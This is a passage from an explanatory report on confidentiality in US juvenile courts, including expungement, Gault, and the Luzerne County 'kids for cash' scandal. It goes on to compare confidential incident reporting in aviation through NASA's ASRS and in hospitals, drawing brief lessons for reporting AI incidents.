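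- If the court dismissed the case, found the child not delinquent or ended a period of supervision successfully, it had to order expungement automatically. The same applied to findings for the least serious offences. Officials then had 60 business days to carry out the order.
- For most other findings of delinquency, the court had to order expungement two years after the case closed, as long as the person had no later finding or conviction and no case pending.
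- People whose offences were too serious for automatic expungement could ask a judge for it after two years. The old law had made them wait five years, and at least until they turned 21. Those found to have committed first-degree murder, or a sex offence that required registration, could not apply.

A police chief could keep the information for up to a year longer by certifying that it was needed for a pending felony investigation. Under the act, police also needed a court's permission to send a child's fingerprints or photograph to the FBI, or to give a school anything beyond spoken information about a current investigation.

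The legislature had good reason to stop relying on people to request expungement. The Illinois Juvenile Justice Commission's *Burdened for Life* (2016) found that only three of every 1,000 juvenile arrests in the state were expunged. Some of those arrests were too serious or too recent to qualify, so the figure doesn't measure how many eligible people failed to apply. But ineligibility alone is unlikely to explain the other 997. Under the old procedure, an officer gave an arrested child an information packet and explained that the arrest record would remain unless someone filed a petition. Few teenagers would have followed this up. The commission also doubted that, after 40 years of new exceptions, anyone could still call the records "confidential" in good faith.

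### Whether less stigma meant less crime

One argument for secrecy was that it would reduce crime. The founders of the juvenile court believed that a child whom judges, police and classmates treat as a criminal will drift away from law-abiding friends, befriend others who are treated the same way, and start to behave like one. Sociologists later called this labelling theory. If the theory is right, the public should get less crime in return for losing access to hearings and records.

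Experiments on diversion, which means dealing with a young offender outside court, come closest to testing the theory. *Formal System Processing of Juveniles* (Petrosino, Turpin-Petrosino and Guckenburg, 2010) combined 29 controlled trials involving 7,304 young people. Each trial used random or nearly random assignment to send some through the juvenile system in the normal way and divert the rest, who either went free or received a service such as counselling. Across the trials, formal processing did not reduce crime. The young people who went through it offended somewhat more on average than those who were diverted, and the gap was largest when diversion included services.

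This is good evidence that contact with a juvenile court can do harm, but weak evidence that secrecy helps. The trials varied whether a child went to court, and none compared a public hearing with a private one. Most took place when juvenile records were at least nominally confidential, so confidentiality did not prevent whatever harm the courts did. Factors other than stigma could also explain the harm. A child on probation has an officer who notices new offences, and may miss school for hearings or befriend other children at court.

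Liberman, Kirk and Kim (2014), in *Labeling Effects of First Juvenile Arrests*, tried to separate two of these explanations using data on 1,249 young people in Chicago. The police arrested 75 of them for the first time during the study, and the researchers matched 58 of these with 126 who had no arrest but had similar families, friends and neighbourhoods. The arrested group later reported more offending and had many more new arrests, but the extra offending explained little of the difference in arrests. The researchers concluded that an arrest makes the authorities more likely to arrest the same person again, whatever that person does. The sample is small, and matching cannot rule out unmeasured differences. If the result is right, however, much of the damage comes from police and court officials, whom most confidentiality laws allow to read the record, and closing the courtroom to newspapers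 would not prevent it.

Secrecy might still help with employers, though the best-known evidence concerns adults. Prescott and Starr (2020), in *Expungement of Criminal Convictions*, obtained records from Michigan, where people at that time had to wait at least five years and then persuade a judge to set a conviction aside. Within a year of having a conviction set aside, people's wages were on average more than 22 percent higher than their earlier earnings would have predicted. Within five years, 4.2 percent had a new conviction, a low rate even compared with the general population.

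Neither number transfers easily to children. The people in the study had already gone years without a conviction and had convinced a judge that they deserved relief, so most of them would probably have stayed out of trouble anyway. Some may have applied because they were about to look for a better job, which would make expungement seem to raise wages more than it did. A teenager may also have no earlier wages to compare with. Both the Michigan study and the Illinois commission found that people seldom use expungement when they have to apply for it. In the Michigan study, only 6.5 percent of those who qualified had obtained an expungement within five years of becoming eligible.

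The evidence that disclosure harms people with juvenile records is stronger than the evidence that secrecy prevents crime. According to Jacobs, a finding of delinquency can now prevent a person from ever owning a gun, block a change in immigration status or disqualify a family from public housing. From 2007 the application form shared by 500 colleges asked about such findings. Sealing or expunging a record can prevent some of these harms, but none of the studies shows whether this also reduces crime.

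### Whether secrecy made children more candid

The founders justified secrecy mainly as a protection from stigma, but some people who worked with the courts also thought it helped children talk. In an early example, Jeter writes that in the private room for delinquent girls, "no strangers are present before whom she hesitates to tell her story", and that the woman in charge nearly always won the girl's trust. The idea was still present in 2006, when a federal judge in Iowa had to decide whether to close a hearing for a teenager charged with supplying heroin that had killed someone. According to The News Media & The Law, one consideration was the need to obtain evidence about "delicate matters". The judge closed the hearing and released redacted records.

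For a time, Chicago heard boys' cases in public and girls' cases in private. Jeter does not report which group told the truth more often, and any difference would have been hard to attribute to privacy, because the girls also had a different official, a friendlier room and different kinds of cases. Her description of the boys' hearings suggests that how the judge spoke to them may have mattered as much as privacy. The judge asked boys for their side of the story without trying to trap them, and these conversations impressed Jeter even though the public was in the room.

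A child deciding whether to confess has more to fear from the judge than from a spectator, and the judge hears everything even in a closed hearing. A rule limiting how the child's words could be used would help. Illinois had an early version in its 1907 law, which kept the evidence in a juvenile case out of other courts. This protected the child from a later prosecution or lawsuit, but not from the juvenile court, which could commit the child to an institution until the age of 21.

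Some modern laws also protect what a child says before or outside the hearing. In Illinois, a probation officer may hold a preliminary conference with the child and the family to see whether they can settle the matter without a petition. If they can't, the court can't admit anything the child said there about the offence when it decides whether the child is delinquent, and a criminal court can't admit it before a conviction. Texas restricts the use of what children say in the mental health screening they receive on entering the juvenile system. Pennsylvania has had a similar rule for screening and assessment since 2008, covering statements and any incriminating information that staff obtain from the child.

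Screening forms ask about drink, drugs, anger and suicidal thoughts, and staff need truthful answers to keep a child safe. But if the answers could be used in court, a competent lawyer would advise the child to say nothing. These laws address that problem by limiting how the answers can be used. Suppose that police in Pennsylvania hold a fifteen-year-old over a stolen car, and he tells a screener that he had been drinking before he drove it. The prosecutor cannot use this to prove that he took the car. But the rule applies only to whether he committed the offence. If other evidence proves that he did, the judge may still consider the drinking when choosing a disposition, and might send him to a residential treatment programme because of what he told the screener.

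These rules are the closest equivalent in juvenile justice to a protected incident report. They resemble evidentiary privilege more than confidentiality, because the people running the system receive the information but the law restricts how they may use it. There appears to be no published study of whether children disclosed more after a state adopted such a rule. Such a study would be difficult because a child who reports more drug use after the law changes may be more honest or may be using more drugs.

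An experiment in medicine tested whether promising confidentiality makes teenagers more willing to disclose sensitive information. In *Influence of Physician Confidentiality Assurances*, Ford and colleagues (1997) randomly assigned 562 pupils at three Californian high schools to hear different recordings of a visit to a doctor, who promised confidentiality in only some of them. Of the pupils who heard a promise, 46.5 percent said they would be willing to tell the doctor about sex, drugs and their mental health, compared with 39 percent of those who heard none. The promise had a larger effect on the proportion who said they would go back, which rose from 53 to 67 percent.

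The pupils were only saying what they would do, and none of them was accused of anything, so a child in detention might respond more strongly to a promise of confidentiality or might not believe it at all. In the same study, 72 percent of pupils were willing to return when the doctor promised complete confidentiality, compared with 62 percent when the doctor explained the exceptions. A screener in Pennsylvania could honestly promise only confidentiality with exceptions, because a judge may still use the child's answers to choose a disposition.

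## What the public lost when juvenile courts worked in private

Closed juvenile courts kept information from neighbours and employers, and sometimes from the child's own lawyer. The U.S. Supreme Court case *Kent v. United States* (1966) concerned a sixteen-year-old in Washington, D.C., whom police had arrested for housebreaking, robbery and rape. The juvenile court had sole power over him unless its judge, after a "full investigation", transferred him to a criminal court. Kent's lawyer asked for a hearing on the transfer and for the social file that court staff had kept during Kent's probation for an earlier offence. According to the Supreme Court, the judge ruled on neither request and ordered the transfer, stating that he had made the full investigation.

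A criminal court then convicted Kent of housebreaking and robbery. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed, holding that a child facing transfer had a right to a hearing, to a lawyer who could see the social file, and to a statement of the judge's reasons. The ruling let the child's lawyer check the judge's work but gave the public no way to do so.

### *In re Gault*

The U.S. Supreme Court's *In re Gault* (1967) dealt with a much pettier offence. In June 1964 a woman in Gila County, Arizona, complained about a lewd telephone call, and the sheriff picked up two boys, one of them fifteen-year-old Gerald Gault. Gerald was on probation because he had been with a boy who stole a wallet. His parents were at work, and nobody left word for them. His mother found out that evening, after she sent his older brother to look for him at the home of the boy picked up with him.

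The next day a probation officer filed a petition that called Gerald "a delinquent minor" without saying what he had done. The family did not see it for two months. The judge held one hearing that afternoon, in his chambers, and another six days later. The neighbour attended neither, although Gerald's mother wanted her to come and say which boy had done the talking. The judge replied that the neighbour didn't have to be there, and he never spoke to her himself. He committed Gerald to the State Industrial School until the age of 21, a term of up to six years, unless he was released sooner. An adult who made the same call faced a fine of $5 to $50 or at most two months in jail.

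Arizona allowed no appeal in juvenile cases, so Gerald's parents petitioned for habeas corpus, which asks a court to decide whether someone's confinement is lawful. At the habeas hearing in August, the witnesses had to reconstruct the case from memory because nobody had transcribed the juvenile hearings. The parents recalled Gerald saying that he had only dialled the number and that his friend had made the remarks. The judge recalled Gerald admitting to some of them. The probation officer agreed with the judge about the first juvenile hearing and with the parents about the second. The judge also said he had considered Gerald "habitually involved in immoral matters", and mentioned a report that Gerald had stolen a baseball glove two years earlier. Nobody had held a hearing on the alleged theft, for "lack of material foundation".

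The Court held that before a judge could find a child delinquent and send him to an institution, the child and his parents must receive written notice of the specific charges, early enough to prepare. The juvenile court must tell them of their right to a lawyer and appoint one if they cannot pay. The child may refuse to incriminate himself, and unless he has validly confessed, the witnesses must testify under oath and face cross-examination. Jacobs adds a transcript and an appeal, but the Court expressly declined to rule on either. It also limited its decision to the finding of delinquency, so it did not regulate how a judge then chose the disposition, where the loss of proportional limits mattered most.

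The vague petition hid the charge mainly from the family that had to answer it, though Arizona's Supreme Court had defended it as a way to bury a child's errors "in the graveyard of the forgotten past". The U.S. Supreme Court called the system's claim of secrecy "more rhetoric than reality". Many juvenile courts routinely gave information to the FBI, the military and private employers who asked, and in most states the police could disclose their own files on children as they saw fit. But the Court said that states could keep juvenile records confidential and protect them better, and it did not order any court to open its hearings or files. In 1971, according to The News Media & The Law, it also declined to give children a right to a jury, which would have brought at least a few members of the public into the room.

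The *Gault* opinion gathered facts about the juvenile courts that would have embarrassed their founders. Half of the country's juvenile judges had no undergraduate degree, a fifth were not members of the bar, and three-quarters spent less than a quarter of their time on children's cases. The U.S. Commission on Civil Rights had reported in 1965 that Southern officials used the courts' wide discretion to punish and intimidate young civil rights demonstrators. In New York, where most children had lawyers, judges dismissed 2,242 of 10,755 boys' cases and 306 of 1,051 girls' cases in a single year for lack of proof. Elsewhere, some children with equally weak cases against them must have gone to institutions. Closed courtrooms made it less likely that anyone would ask about these problems, but they don't fully explain the public's ignorance, since a judge's education was never confidential.

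### Secrecy against a fair trial and a free press

Jacobs describes three more cases from the 1970s in which states tried to protect juvenile records and lost. In *Davis v. Alaska* (1974), prosecutors relied on a young witness named Green to identify the defendant. The defence wanted to ask about Green's juvenile record to suggest that he was biased, but Alaska's law forbade it. Chief Justice Burger ruled that the defendant's right to test the evidence against him mattered more than any "temporary embarrassment" to Green and his family. Burger noted that Alaska could still keep Green's record secret by doing without his testimony.

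The other two cases concerned newspapers. In *Oklahoma Publishing v. District Court* (1977), a judge had ordered the press not to identify a child, and in *Smith v. Daily Mail* (1979), a West Virginia statute barred newspapers from naming accused children. The Court held that a state could not stop the press from publishing an accused child's name if reporters had obtained it lawfully. Justice Rehnquist agreed with the result in *Smith* because the statute did not cover electronic media, so it could hardly have kept anyone anonymous. He still thought that publicity harmed children, and he warned that an employer could find in a local newspaper's archive what the state had expunged.

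These rulings protect reporters who publish what they already know. They give nobody a right to enter a closed courtroom or read a sealed file, and as of 2009 the Court had not decided whether the public had such a right. A state that wants to keep a child's name secret therefore has to control who learns it, because it can do little once a reporter has the name. *Davis* also limits the state's power to keep records secret, since sealing one person's record may leave someone else unable to defend themselves.

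### Luzerne County

A scandal in Luzerne County, Pennsylvania, shows how badly a juvenile court could go wrong decades after *Gault*. The fullest account comes from the Interbranch Commission on Juvenile Justice (2010), which all three branches of state government set up. It heard more than 60 witnesses over eleven days of public hearings.

Mark Ciavarella became the county's juvenile judge in 1996. His friend Michael Conahan ran the courthouse as president judge from 2002 to 2006. In January 2002 Conahan signed an agreement to house children at PA Child Care, a new private detention centre, at an annual rent of $1,314,000. At the end of that year he cut off funding for the county's own detention centre, which state officials had found safe, and it closed. In 2004 the county leased the private centre for 20 years at a cost of about $58 million.

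Federal prosecutors charged that the two judges had secretly taken more than $2.8 million from the centre's builder and one of its owners, in what the press called the "kids for cash" affair. According to the indictment, they received $997,600 for helping to get the centre built, $1 million when a sister centre opened in 2005, $150,000 for an extension in 2006, and hundreds of thousands more that they demanded afterwards. Ciavarella admitted receiving money but called it a "finder's fee". Conahan agreed in April 2010 to plead guilty to racketeering, and a jury convicted Ciavarella of racketeering the following year.

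Ciavarella told pupils at school assemblies that he would send them away if they misbehaved, and he did. A sixteen-year-old on the honour roll made a rude gesture at a police officer and spent two months in PA Child Care and six in another institution. A thirteen-year-old spent 48 days there for pushing his mother's boyfriend and throwing a piece of steak at him. At an occasional session called "fine court", Ciavarella had officers handcuff and detain an eleven-year-old who could not pay $488.50.

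Pennsylvania's Supreme Court later appointed Arthur Grim, a judge from another county, to review the cases. He counted 1,866 cases between 2003 and May 2008 in which the child had no lawyer. After reading a sample of 100 transcripts, he concluded that none of these children had knowingly given up the right to a lawyer. In October 2009 the court threw out all of Ciavarella's juvenile findings from that period, including those against children who did have lawyers, because it could not trust that he had judged anyone impartially. The commission expected the order to cover about 4,000 cases.

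The court also ordered the records of those cases expunged, which helped the children but hurt some of their victims. One family lost the order that kept a violent pupil away from their child, and other victims lost the compensation that Ciavarella had awarded them. Expungement could also have destroyed evidence that people needed for lawsuits over the scandal, but the court had already agreed to keep such records under seal until the litigation ended.

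Several people had tried to raise the alarm. In 2007 Jonathan Ursiak, a new assistant public defender, watched children admit to offences without a lawyer or any discussion of their right to one. He told the chief public defender, Basil Russin, who said the office could not take on more clients. Ursiak then helped the Juvenile Law Center in Philadelphia gather evidence, and in April 2008 the center asked Pennsylvania's Supreme Court to intervene. The Supreme Court refused on January 8, 2009, after learning that Ciavarella had left juvenile court and that children there were now told about their right to a lawyer. Federal prosecutors filed charges 18 days later, and within a week the Supreme Court withdrew its refusal. The owner who had paid the judges helped investigators by secretly recording his conversations with them.

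### How much secrecy contributed

The Interbranch Commission on Juvenile Justice wrote of Ciavarella, "His practices were no secret." Prosecutors, defence lawyers and probation officers had watched him at work for years. A Wilkes-Barre newspaper, the *Times Leader*, described his methods in a two-day series in 2004, and the next year he kept his seat with over 59 percent of the vote. Russin said that schools, parents and police loved the policy.

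People in the courtroom had reasons not to object. Two prosecutors accepted the forms waiving children's right to a lawyer because everyone else accepted them. Russin thought Ciavarella's harshness was within a judge's discretion. Others were afraid. When Chester Muroski, the judge in charge of abuse and neglect cases, threatened to use his powers to get more money for the children in those cases, Conahan moved him to the criminal court within days. Pennsylvania's lawyers have a professional duty to report serious misconduct by a judge, but the board that investigates judges said no lawyer present at these hearings had done so.

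Many insiders already knew about the problem, so opening the court to the public would not by itself have solved it, but an outsider might have been freer to act. The father of the boy who threw the steak contacted county commissioners, state representatives, the governor's office and members of Congress, without success. He then went to the *Times Leader*, and Ciavarella released the boy five days after its article appeared. This is only one case, and the judge might have released him soon anyway, but publicity seems to have worked after private appeals failed.

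Pennsylvania law opened juvenile hearings to the public when a child of at least 14 faced a felony charge, or a child of at least 12 faced a charge such as murder or robbery. The public had no similar right to attend hearings for minor offences, such as the case of the thrown steak, although Ciavarella's most disproportionate orders were for offences like this.

Other kinds of secrecy probably did more harm than the closed courtroom. State auditors found that PA Child Care had made a 28 percent profit, or $1.2 million, in its first ten months. In December 2004 the company sued to stop them from releasing what it called trade secrets, and asked the court to seal the lawsuit. Conahan, who had taken money from one of the company's owners, granted both requests, neither of which protected a child. The auditors had to suspend their work and could not discuss their findings with the county. A higher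 court overruled him nearly a year later, but the final audit did not appear until January 2008. It showed that the county had been overpaying by about $2 million a year.

The state's Judicial Conduct Board, which investigates judges, also worked in secret. In September 2006 it received an anonymous eight-page letter, with names, dates and docket numbers, that accused Conahan of favouring his friends and steering cases. The board's chief lawyer took over seven months to tell its members about the letter. They postponed the matter and never returned to it, and none of them read the full letter until 2009. Under the state constitution, complaints stay confidential unless the board files formal charges. The commission had to go to court and then negotiate at length before the board would explain what had happened. In 2008 the board disciplined judges in 24 cases, 22 of which ended in private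 reprimands.

The letter's writer wanted anonymity for fear of retaliation, which was reasonable given what had happened to Muroski. The board's confidentiality could protect such a person, but it also kept outsiders from seeing that the board had done nothing. A confidential reporting system for AI incidents would carry the same risk, because the secrecy that encourages a good report may also hide the recipient's failure to act on it.

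A state agency collected statistics that could have exposed Ciavarella but left them out of its annual reports. In 2004 children gave up their right to a lawyer in 50.2 percent of delinquency proceedings in his court, compared with 4.8 percent across Pennsylvania. The agency compiled these figures only when the Juvenile Law Center asked for them in 2008.

The agency did share figures on how many children judges sent away. In 2003 Luzerne County had less than 3 percent of the state's population but 22 percent of its placements. When a state legislator asked about this in 2005, the agency's director telephoned Ciavarella, who assured him that every child he had sent away needed placement. The public could find out that Ciavarella was severe, and many people approved, but they had no comparable way to learn how often he ignored the right to a lawyer.

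The payments were better hidden than any of this, behind backdated contracts and false financial disclosures, so a reporter could have attended every hearing without learning of them. The commission also noted that Ciavarella was sending away an unusually large number of children by 1999, before the private centre opened. Bribery can't explain those early cases, and better scrutiny of his ordinary work might have stopped them.

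### Reopening the courts

Many states had started to reopen their juvenile courts long before the scandal. According to Jacobs, liberals in the 1980s complained that children received second-class justice, and wanted the public to watch. Conservatives wanted young offenders to answer for what they had done, and their case grew stronger as violent youth crime rose. By 2014 at least 21 states required or allowed open hearings for children accused of serious or repeated offences. California admitted the public to certain gang cases, and Wisconsin let reporters in if they did not reveal the child's name. Michigan went further in 1988 by making openness the general rule.

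Laws that open only serious juvenile cases to the public do a poor job of exposing bad judges. They let the press report on the children facing the most damaging accusations but keep routine cases closed, even though a judge who denies children a lawyer is at least as likely to do so in a shoplifting case as in a robbery case.

Some states experimented with dependency hearings, which concern children whose parents may have abused or neglected them. At least 12 had opened these hearings by 2003, according to The American Prospect, a political magazine that summarised three of the experiments:

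- Minnesota studied its open hearings for three years, ending in 2001. Attendance rose slightly in many instances. The audience usually numbered fewer than five and consisted mostly of relatives and foster parents.
- Arizona began a pilot programme in 2003 and found a similar lack of interest.
- Connecticut opened hearings in one courthouse, in Middletown, and monitored them for a year. Few members of the public came and even fewer reporters. The judge blamed the limits on access, since reporters could hear testimony but could not read the records to check it.

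The Minnesota and Arizona studies found little evidence that openness would severely harm children. This is mildly reassuring, but a hearing attended by three relatives is not much more public than a closed one, so the studies could hardly have detected the harm that critics feared from wide publicity. They also don't show what happens in delinquency cases. A child who has suffered abuse and a child accused of theft have different reasons to want privacy, and an employer is more likely to hold the theft against a child than abuse the child suffered.

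Jack Kresnak covered juvenile justice for the *Detroit Free Press* for 20 years, starting soon after Michigan opened its juvenile courts. "Confidentiality has killed children over and over again," he told The News Media & The Law, because it hid failures by the agencies that were supposed to protect them. Under the old rule, a reporter had to ask permission from the judge, who might have something to hide. After the change, judges pointed Kresnak to cases that needed attention. He still thought newspapers should be careful about printing a child's name, especially now that the internet preserves it.

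Robert Schwartz, who directed the Juvenile Law Center, recalled that "nobody showed up" when courts opened. He blamed newspapers that were short of money and staff. The three experiments support him, but they don't refute Kresnak, whose argument requires only that a reporter be able to walk in at any time. A judge who knows a reporter could come in may behave better even in an empty courtroom, although none of these sources measured whether judges do. The possibility of a visit is a weak safeguard if years pass without one, and a newspaper with no reporter covering the courts will not notice a pattern that takes hundreds of cases to see.

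Barbara White Stack of the *Pittsburgh Post-Gazette* found one such pattern in court files. According to The American Prospect, she looked at 100 cases in which children in group homes or detention centres said that someone there had abused them. Judges and other officials had believed the allegation in only three. They were more than ten times as likely to believe children who accused their parents. The gap was a good reason to investigate, though it doesn't prove that the officials were wrong, since the evidence in the two kinds of case may have differed. She could not have found the gap by sitting through a few hearings, and the finding did not require her to name any of the children.

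### Protecting a child without shielding an institution

A juvenile court's files contain the child's private history, but they also show how officials handled the case, including whether the child had a lawyer, how long the hearing took, what reasons the judge gave and which institution received the child. When a state closes the hearing and seals the file, it hides details such as a diagnosis, which could hurt the child for years if disclosed. It also hides facts that would mainly hurt the judge, such as a decision to send a child away after a two-minute hearing.

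The two can be hard to separate, because an outsider may need the social file to judge whether a disposition suited the child. But much of what went wrong in Luzerne County was visible without it. Grim and the Interbranch Commission on Juvenile Justice both quoted transcripts, with the children's names removed, in which Ciavarella decided a case in about a dozen lines. In one, he sends away an eighth-grade girl on a drug charge without any mention of a lawyer.

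The commission considered making all juvenile hearings open unless a judge closed them, but decided against it. It feared that news stories would stay online and follow children for life, and it thought it impractical to let people into a hearing and then forbid them to repeat what they heard. It preferred to strengthen appeals and judicial discipline. Whether this is enough depends on how well other safeguards can replace public observers.

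A lawyer can read the social file, challenge the judge and keep the child's secrets. *Kent* and *Gault* both relied on this. But lawyers were present in Luzerne County's juvenile court, and most of them did nothing. Russin assigned what he called "a portion of one" defender to the court. One mother testified that her son was innocent but the family's lawyer had advised him to admit to throwing rocks. Another lawyer who knew Ciavarella's court said the advice made sense because a denial could have meant a longer confinement. Lawyers protect the public's interest only if they are independent of the judge, have time for their cases and are willing to complain to someone outside the courthouse.

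**Transcripts.** Nobody could establish what Gerald Gault had admitted, because the court kept no transcript. In Luzerne County, Grim could use the transcripts to prove what Ciavarella had failed to say. A transcript can provide this evidence even if it stays sealed, provided that someone other than the judge has the right to read it. The commission also wanted judges to state on the record why they had chosen a disposition and why it was necessary to remove a child from home, which would let a reviewer assess the reasons as well as the result.

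**Appeals.** A higher court can publish its criticism of a judge without naming the child, under a title such as "In re A.M." In that 2001 case, the court ruled against Ciavarella for sending a thirteen-year-old into detention without telling him of his right to a lawyer. Ciavarella told the *Times Leader*, "I'll never do it again," but he continued to do it for years. Few families appealed. The father of the girl who had gestured at the police officer asked about an appeal and learned that it would be expensive and that her confinement would end first. Many dispositions last 120 days or less, so the commission recommended that appeals take no more than 90 days. Even a fast appeal corrects only one case, and a child without a lawyer is unlikely to file one.

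A published table showing the share of children without lawyers in each court would have exposed Judge Ciavarella by 2003 at the latest, without identifying any child. The director of the agency that held the figures argued that numbers alone could not show whether a judge's decisions were wrong, since that depended on the offences and the children's histories. This is a fair point about placements but a weaker one about lawyers, because a rate of children without lawyers ten times the state average needs an explanation whatever the children had done. Investigators can use such statistics to decide which transcripts to read.

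Published figures can also identify a child if the numbers are small. If a rural county reports that it sent away one thirteen-year-old girl last year, for arson, people at her school will know who she is. The state could combine several years or several counties, but then a bad judge would be harder to spot. For figures that are too revealing to publish, the state could adapt the commission's proposal for the Judicial Conduct Board. The commission wanted an outside administrator, bound by the same confidentiality rules as the board, to read the complaints and ask why the board had not acted on some of them. It also wanted the board to list every pending case each year by number alone. The lists would then have shown a letter received in September 2006 as unresolved year after year, without revealing its sender or the judge it accused.

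## How confidential reporting systems obtain disclosures

A pilot who misunderstands an instruction and lands safely may be the only person who knows how close the flight came to a crash. Aviation authorities have tried to collect accounts of such incidents since the early 1940s, according to Reynard in *The Acquisition and Use of Incident Data*. For decades their programmes had disappointing results because pilots hesitated to describe their own errors to an authority that could punish them. The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which Reynard directed and NASA has run since 1976, did much better. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew now generally send it more than 10,000 reports a month, and it has received over 2.3 million, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026).

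### Why the regulator handed collection to NASA

On December 1, 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain on its way into Dulles Airport, near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood a controller's clearance and descended too early. NASA's *ASRS*, a paper on the case for confidential reporting, recounts that a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots but had no way to warn those of other airlines. Linda Connell, who later directed NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), adds in *Safety through confidentiality*, an article from the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association, that United did tell the Federal Aviation Administration, which did not know what to do with the information.

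In the spring of 1975 the FAA opened its own reporting programme. It promised not to use a report against the person who sent it and offered a limited penalty waiver. Pilots' organisations did not trust the promise. Eisenbraun (1980), in *The Aviation Safety Reporting System*, traces their suspicion to an earlier study of near-collisions, for which they had helped gather data. They believed that the FAA had manipulated some of the data and left some out. According to AOPA, the programme had received no reports after six months, while Eisenbraun describes the flow as light. The Air Line Pilots Association told the FAA that a reporting system could work only if someone other than the FAA received the reports.

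The FAA turned to NASA to run the reporting system. NASA had no power over pilots and wanted the data for its research on human error. The FAA also agreed to keep airline names and aircraft makes and models out of the database, and the main aviation organisations then recommended the system to their members. *NASA Aviation Safety Reporting System Quarterly Report Number 76-1* (Billings, Lauber and colleagues, 1976) recorded 1,464 reports in the first three months, more than 99 percent of which included the reporter's name.

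The FAA's own programme had already offered a penalty waiver, so the waiver alone cannot explain the difference. Sending reports to NASA instead of the FAA probably mattered a great deal, but the organisations' support came at the same time, and the numbers don't show how much each contributed. NASA is also not fully independent, because the FAA pays for the system. When Connell retired in 2018, she said its funding had been flat since 1997.

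### A report's path through ASRS

In *Safe for Whom?*, a CircleID article about a proposed AI scheme, Gabriel Accascina describes his own report of flying through the corner of tightly controlled airspace in California. Another radio call had blocked part of the controller's message, and he thought he had been cleared to enter when the controller had told him to remain clear.

Under the current rules, set out in the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), a pilot fills in a form online or on paper to make a report. The pilot describes what happened in the main part of the form and gives a name and contact details on an identification strip at the top.

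Two analysts, typically former pilots or controllers, read each report within five working days, according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*. If something is unclear, they can call the reporter. In the late 1970s, by Eisenbraun's account, about 16 percent of reports needed a call, and the analysts reached about 70 percent of those reporters.

NASA then stamps the strip with the date and returns it to the pilot as a receipt, without keeping a copy. The analysts delete the names of people and companies, and may replace an airport's name with "ZZZ". After processing the report, NASA destroys the original. The pilot therefore files a confidential report, which is soon de-identified. In 1980 NASA aimed to remove the identifying details within 72 hours.

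A sealed juvenile record stays confidential only as long as officials obey the law. The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) relies on officials for only a few days, after which NASA no longer has the reporter's name and cannot reveal it to the FAA, a court or a journalist. The FAA says there has been no breach of confidentiality under NASA's management.

Some de-identified reports go into a database that anyone can search. In 2018 it held about 7 percent of all reports, those the analysts had selected for closer study. NASA's *ASRS Database Online* warns that nobody has verified the reports, and Reynard explains that analysts may not check a pilot's story with anyone else. The public can learn from the database that tired crews miss a certain kind of instruction, but not which airline overworks its crews.

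When a report describes an urgent hazard, NASA sends an alert to whoever can fix it. In one case, pilots complained that mirrors at a solar power plant in the California desert were blinding them. The FAA had approved the plant. NASA issued an alert, the news reached the state's energy commission, and the plant eventually repositioned its mirrors. Such alerts are rare. In February 2026, NASA received 8,846 reports and issued 36 alerts.

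### The penalty waiver and its exclusions

The FAA may still learn about Accascina's flight from radar or from the controller. It cannot use his report, but it can open a case based on this other evidence and find that he broke the rules. He could then produce the stamped strip, and the FAA would not fine him or suspend his licence if he met four conditions:

- The violation was inadvertent.
- It did not involve a crime, an accident, or conduct that showed he was unqualified or incompetent to fly.
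- The FAA had not found him in violation of its rules in the previous five years.
- He could prove that he had sent the report within ten days of the violation, or of the date when he knew or should have known about it.

The waiver cancels the penalty but leaves the finding in place. That finding counts against the pilot under the third condition, so a pilot who has used the waiver normally cannot use it again for five years. The first condition also causes disputes, because the FAA sometimes argues that a pilot acted deliberately. AOPA warns that on appeal the pilot has to prove otherwise.

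The exclusions differ in how much protection they remove. If a report describes a crime, NASA sends it to the Justice Department and the FAA with the reporter's name attached. A pilot who admits to deliberately breaking an aviation rule, without committing a crime, loses the penalty waiver, but NASA still removes the name and the FAA still cannot use the report. Without these protections, pilots would have a strong reason to leave out anything that looked deliberate.

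Reynard thought that a reporting system might succeed without a penalty waiver, but that it was essential to ban the use of reports against the people who filed them. The history of ASRS gives him some support. The original waiver was much broader and protected everyone involved in an incident if any one of them reported it in time. In 1979 the FAA's administrator, Langhorne Bond, attacked this "blanket immunity" because he believed it kept the FAA from enforcing its rules. After pilots protested, the two sides agreed on roughly the present conditions. Reports kept coming after the change, and their number rose from about 400 a month in the early days to an average of 8,841 a month in 2023. This suggests that the broader waiver was not necessary, although online filing and airlines that forward copies of their internal reports have also raised the total.

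### Accidents

In American aviation law, an accident generally involves death, serious injury or substantial damage to the aircraft. NASA forwards any accident report, with the reporter's name, to the FAA and to the National Transportation Safety Board, an independent agency that investigates accidents. It forwarded 12 such reports in the program's first three months. The reporter loses both confidentiality and the penalty waiver, and NASA writes to them afterwards to explain why.

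The Safety Board publishes the evidence from its investigations, its conclusions about the cause, and the name of the airline. The public learned about the earlier United flight from the board's investigation of Flight 514. Like NASA, the board has no power to regulate or punish anyone. Although its reports are public, federal law bars their use in lawsuits for damages.

In American aviation, confidentiality mostly covers events in which nobody was badly hurt. Families who lose someone in a crash can find out which company was flying the plane and what went wrong. Several states made a similar distinction when they reopened their juvenile courts to the public, but it suits aviation better because a regulator can learn from a routine near miss without publishing a name.

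### Privilege in American hospitals

The US Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 protects reports differently. A hospital can voluntarily send information about errors to a patient safety organisation, a body that the federal government has listed as qualified to analyse it. Both the hospital and the organisation know who was involved and may keep the record, which the act makes confidential and protects with an evidentiary privilege.

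Suppose a nurse gives a patient ten times the right dose of a drug. The hospital investigates, concludes that two vials look almost identical, and sends its analysis to a patient safety organisation. If the patient sues, her lawyer cannot obtain the analysis, but he can still obtain her medical chart, question the nurse under oath and hire an expert to examine the vials. The privilege covers what the hospital prepared for the safety system, but not the underlying facts if they can be found another way. A judge may release a protected record for a criminal case after examining it in private, if it contains important evidence of a crime and that evidence is not reasonably available elsewhere.

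Hospitals have tried to extend the privilege beyond its scope. In 2017 Florida's Supreme Court held that it did not cover reports of serious incidents that state law already required hospitals to keep. Under the opposite ruling, a hospital could have withheld a required report from patients by also placing it in a voluntary safety system.

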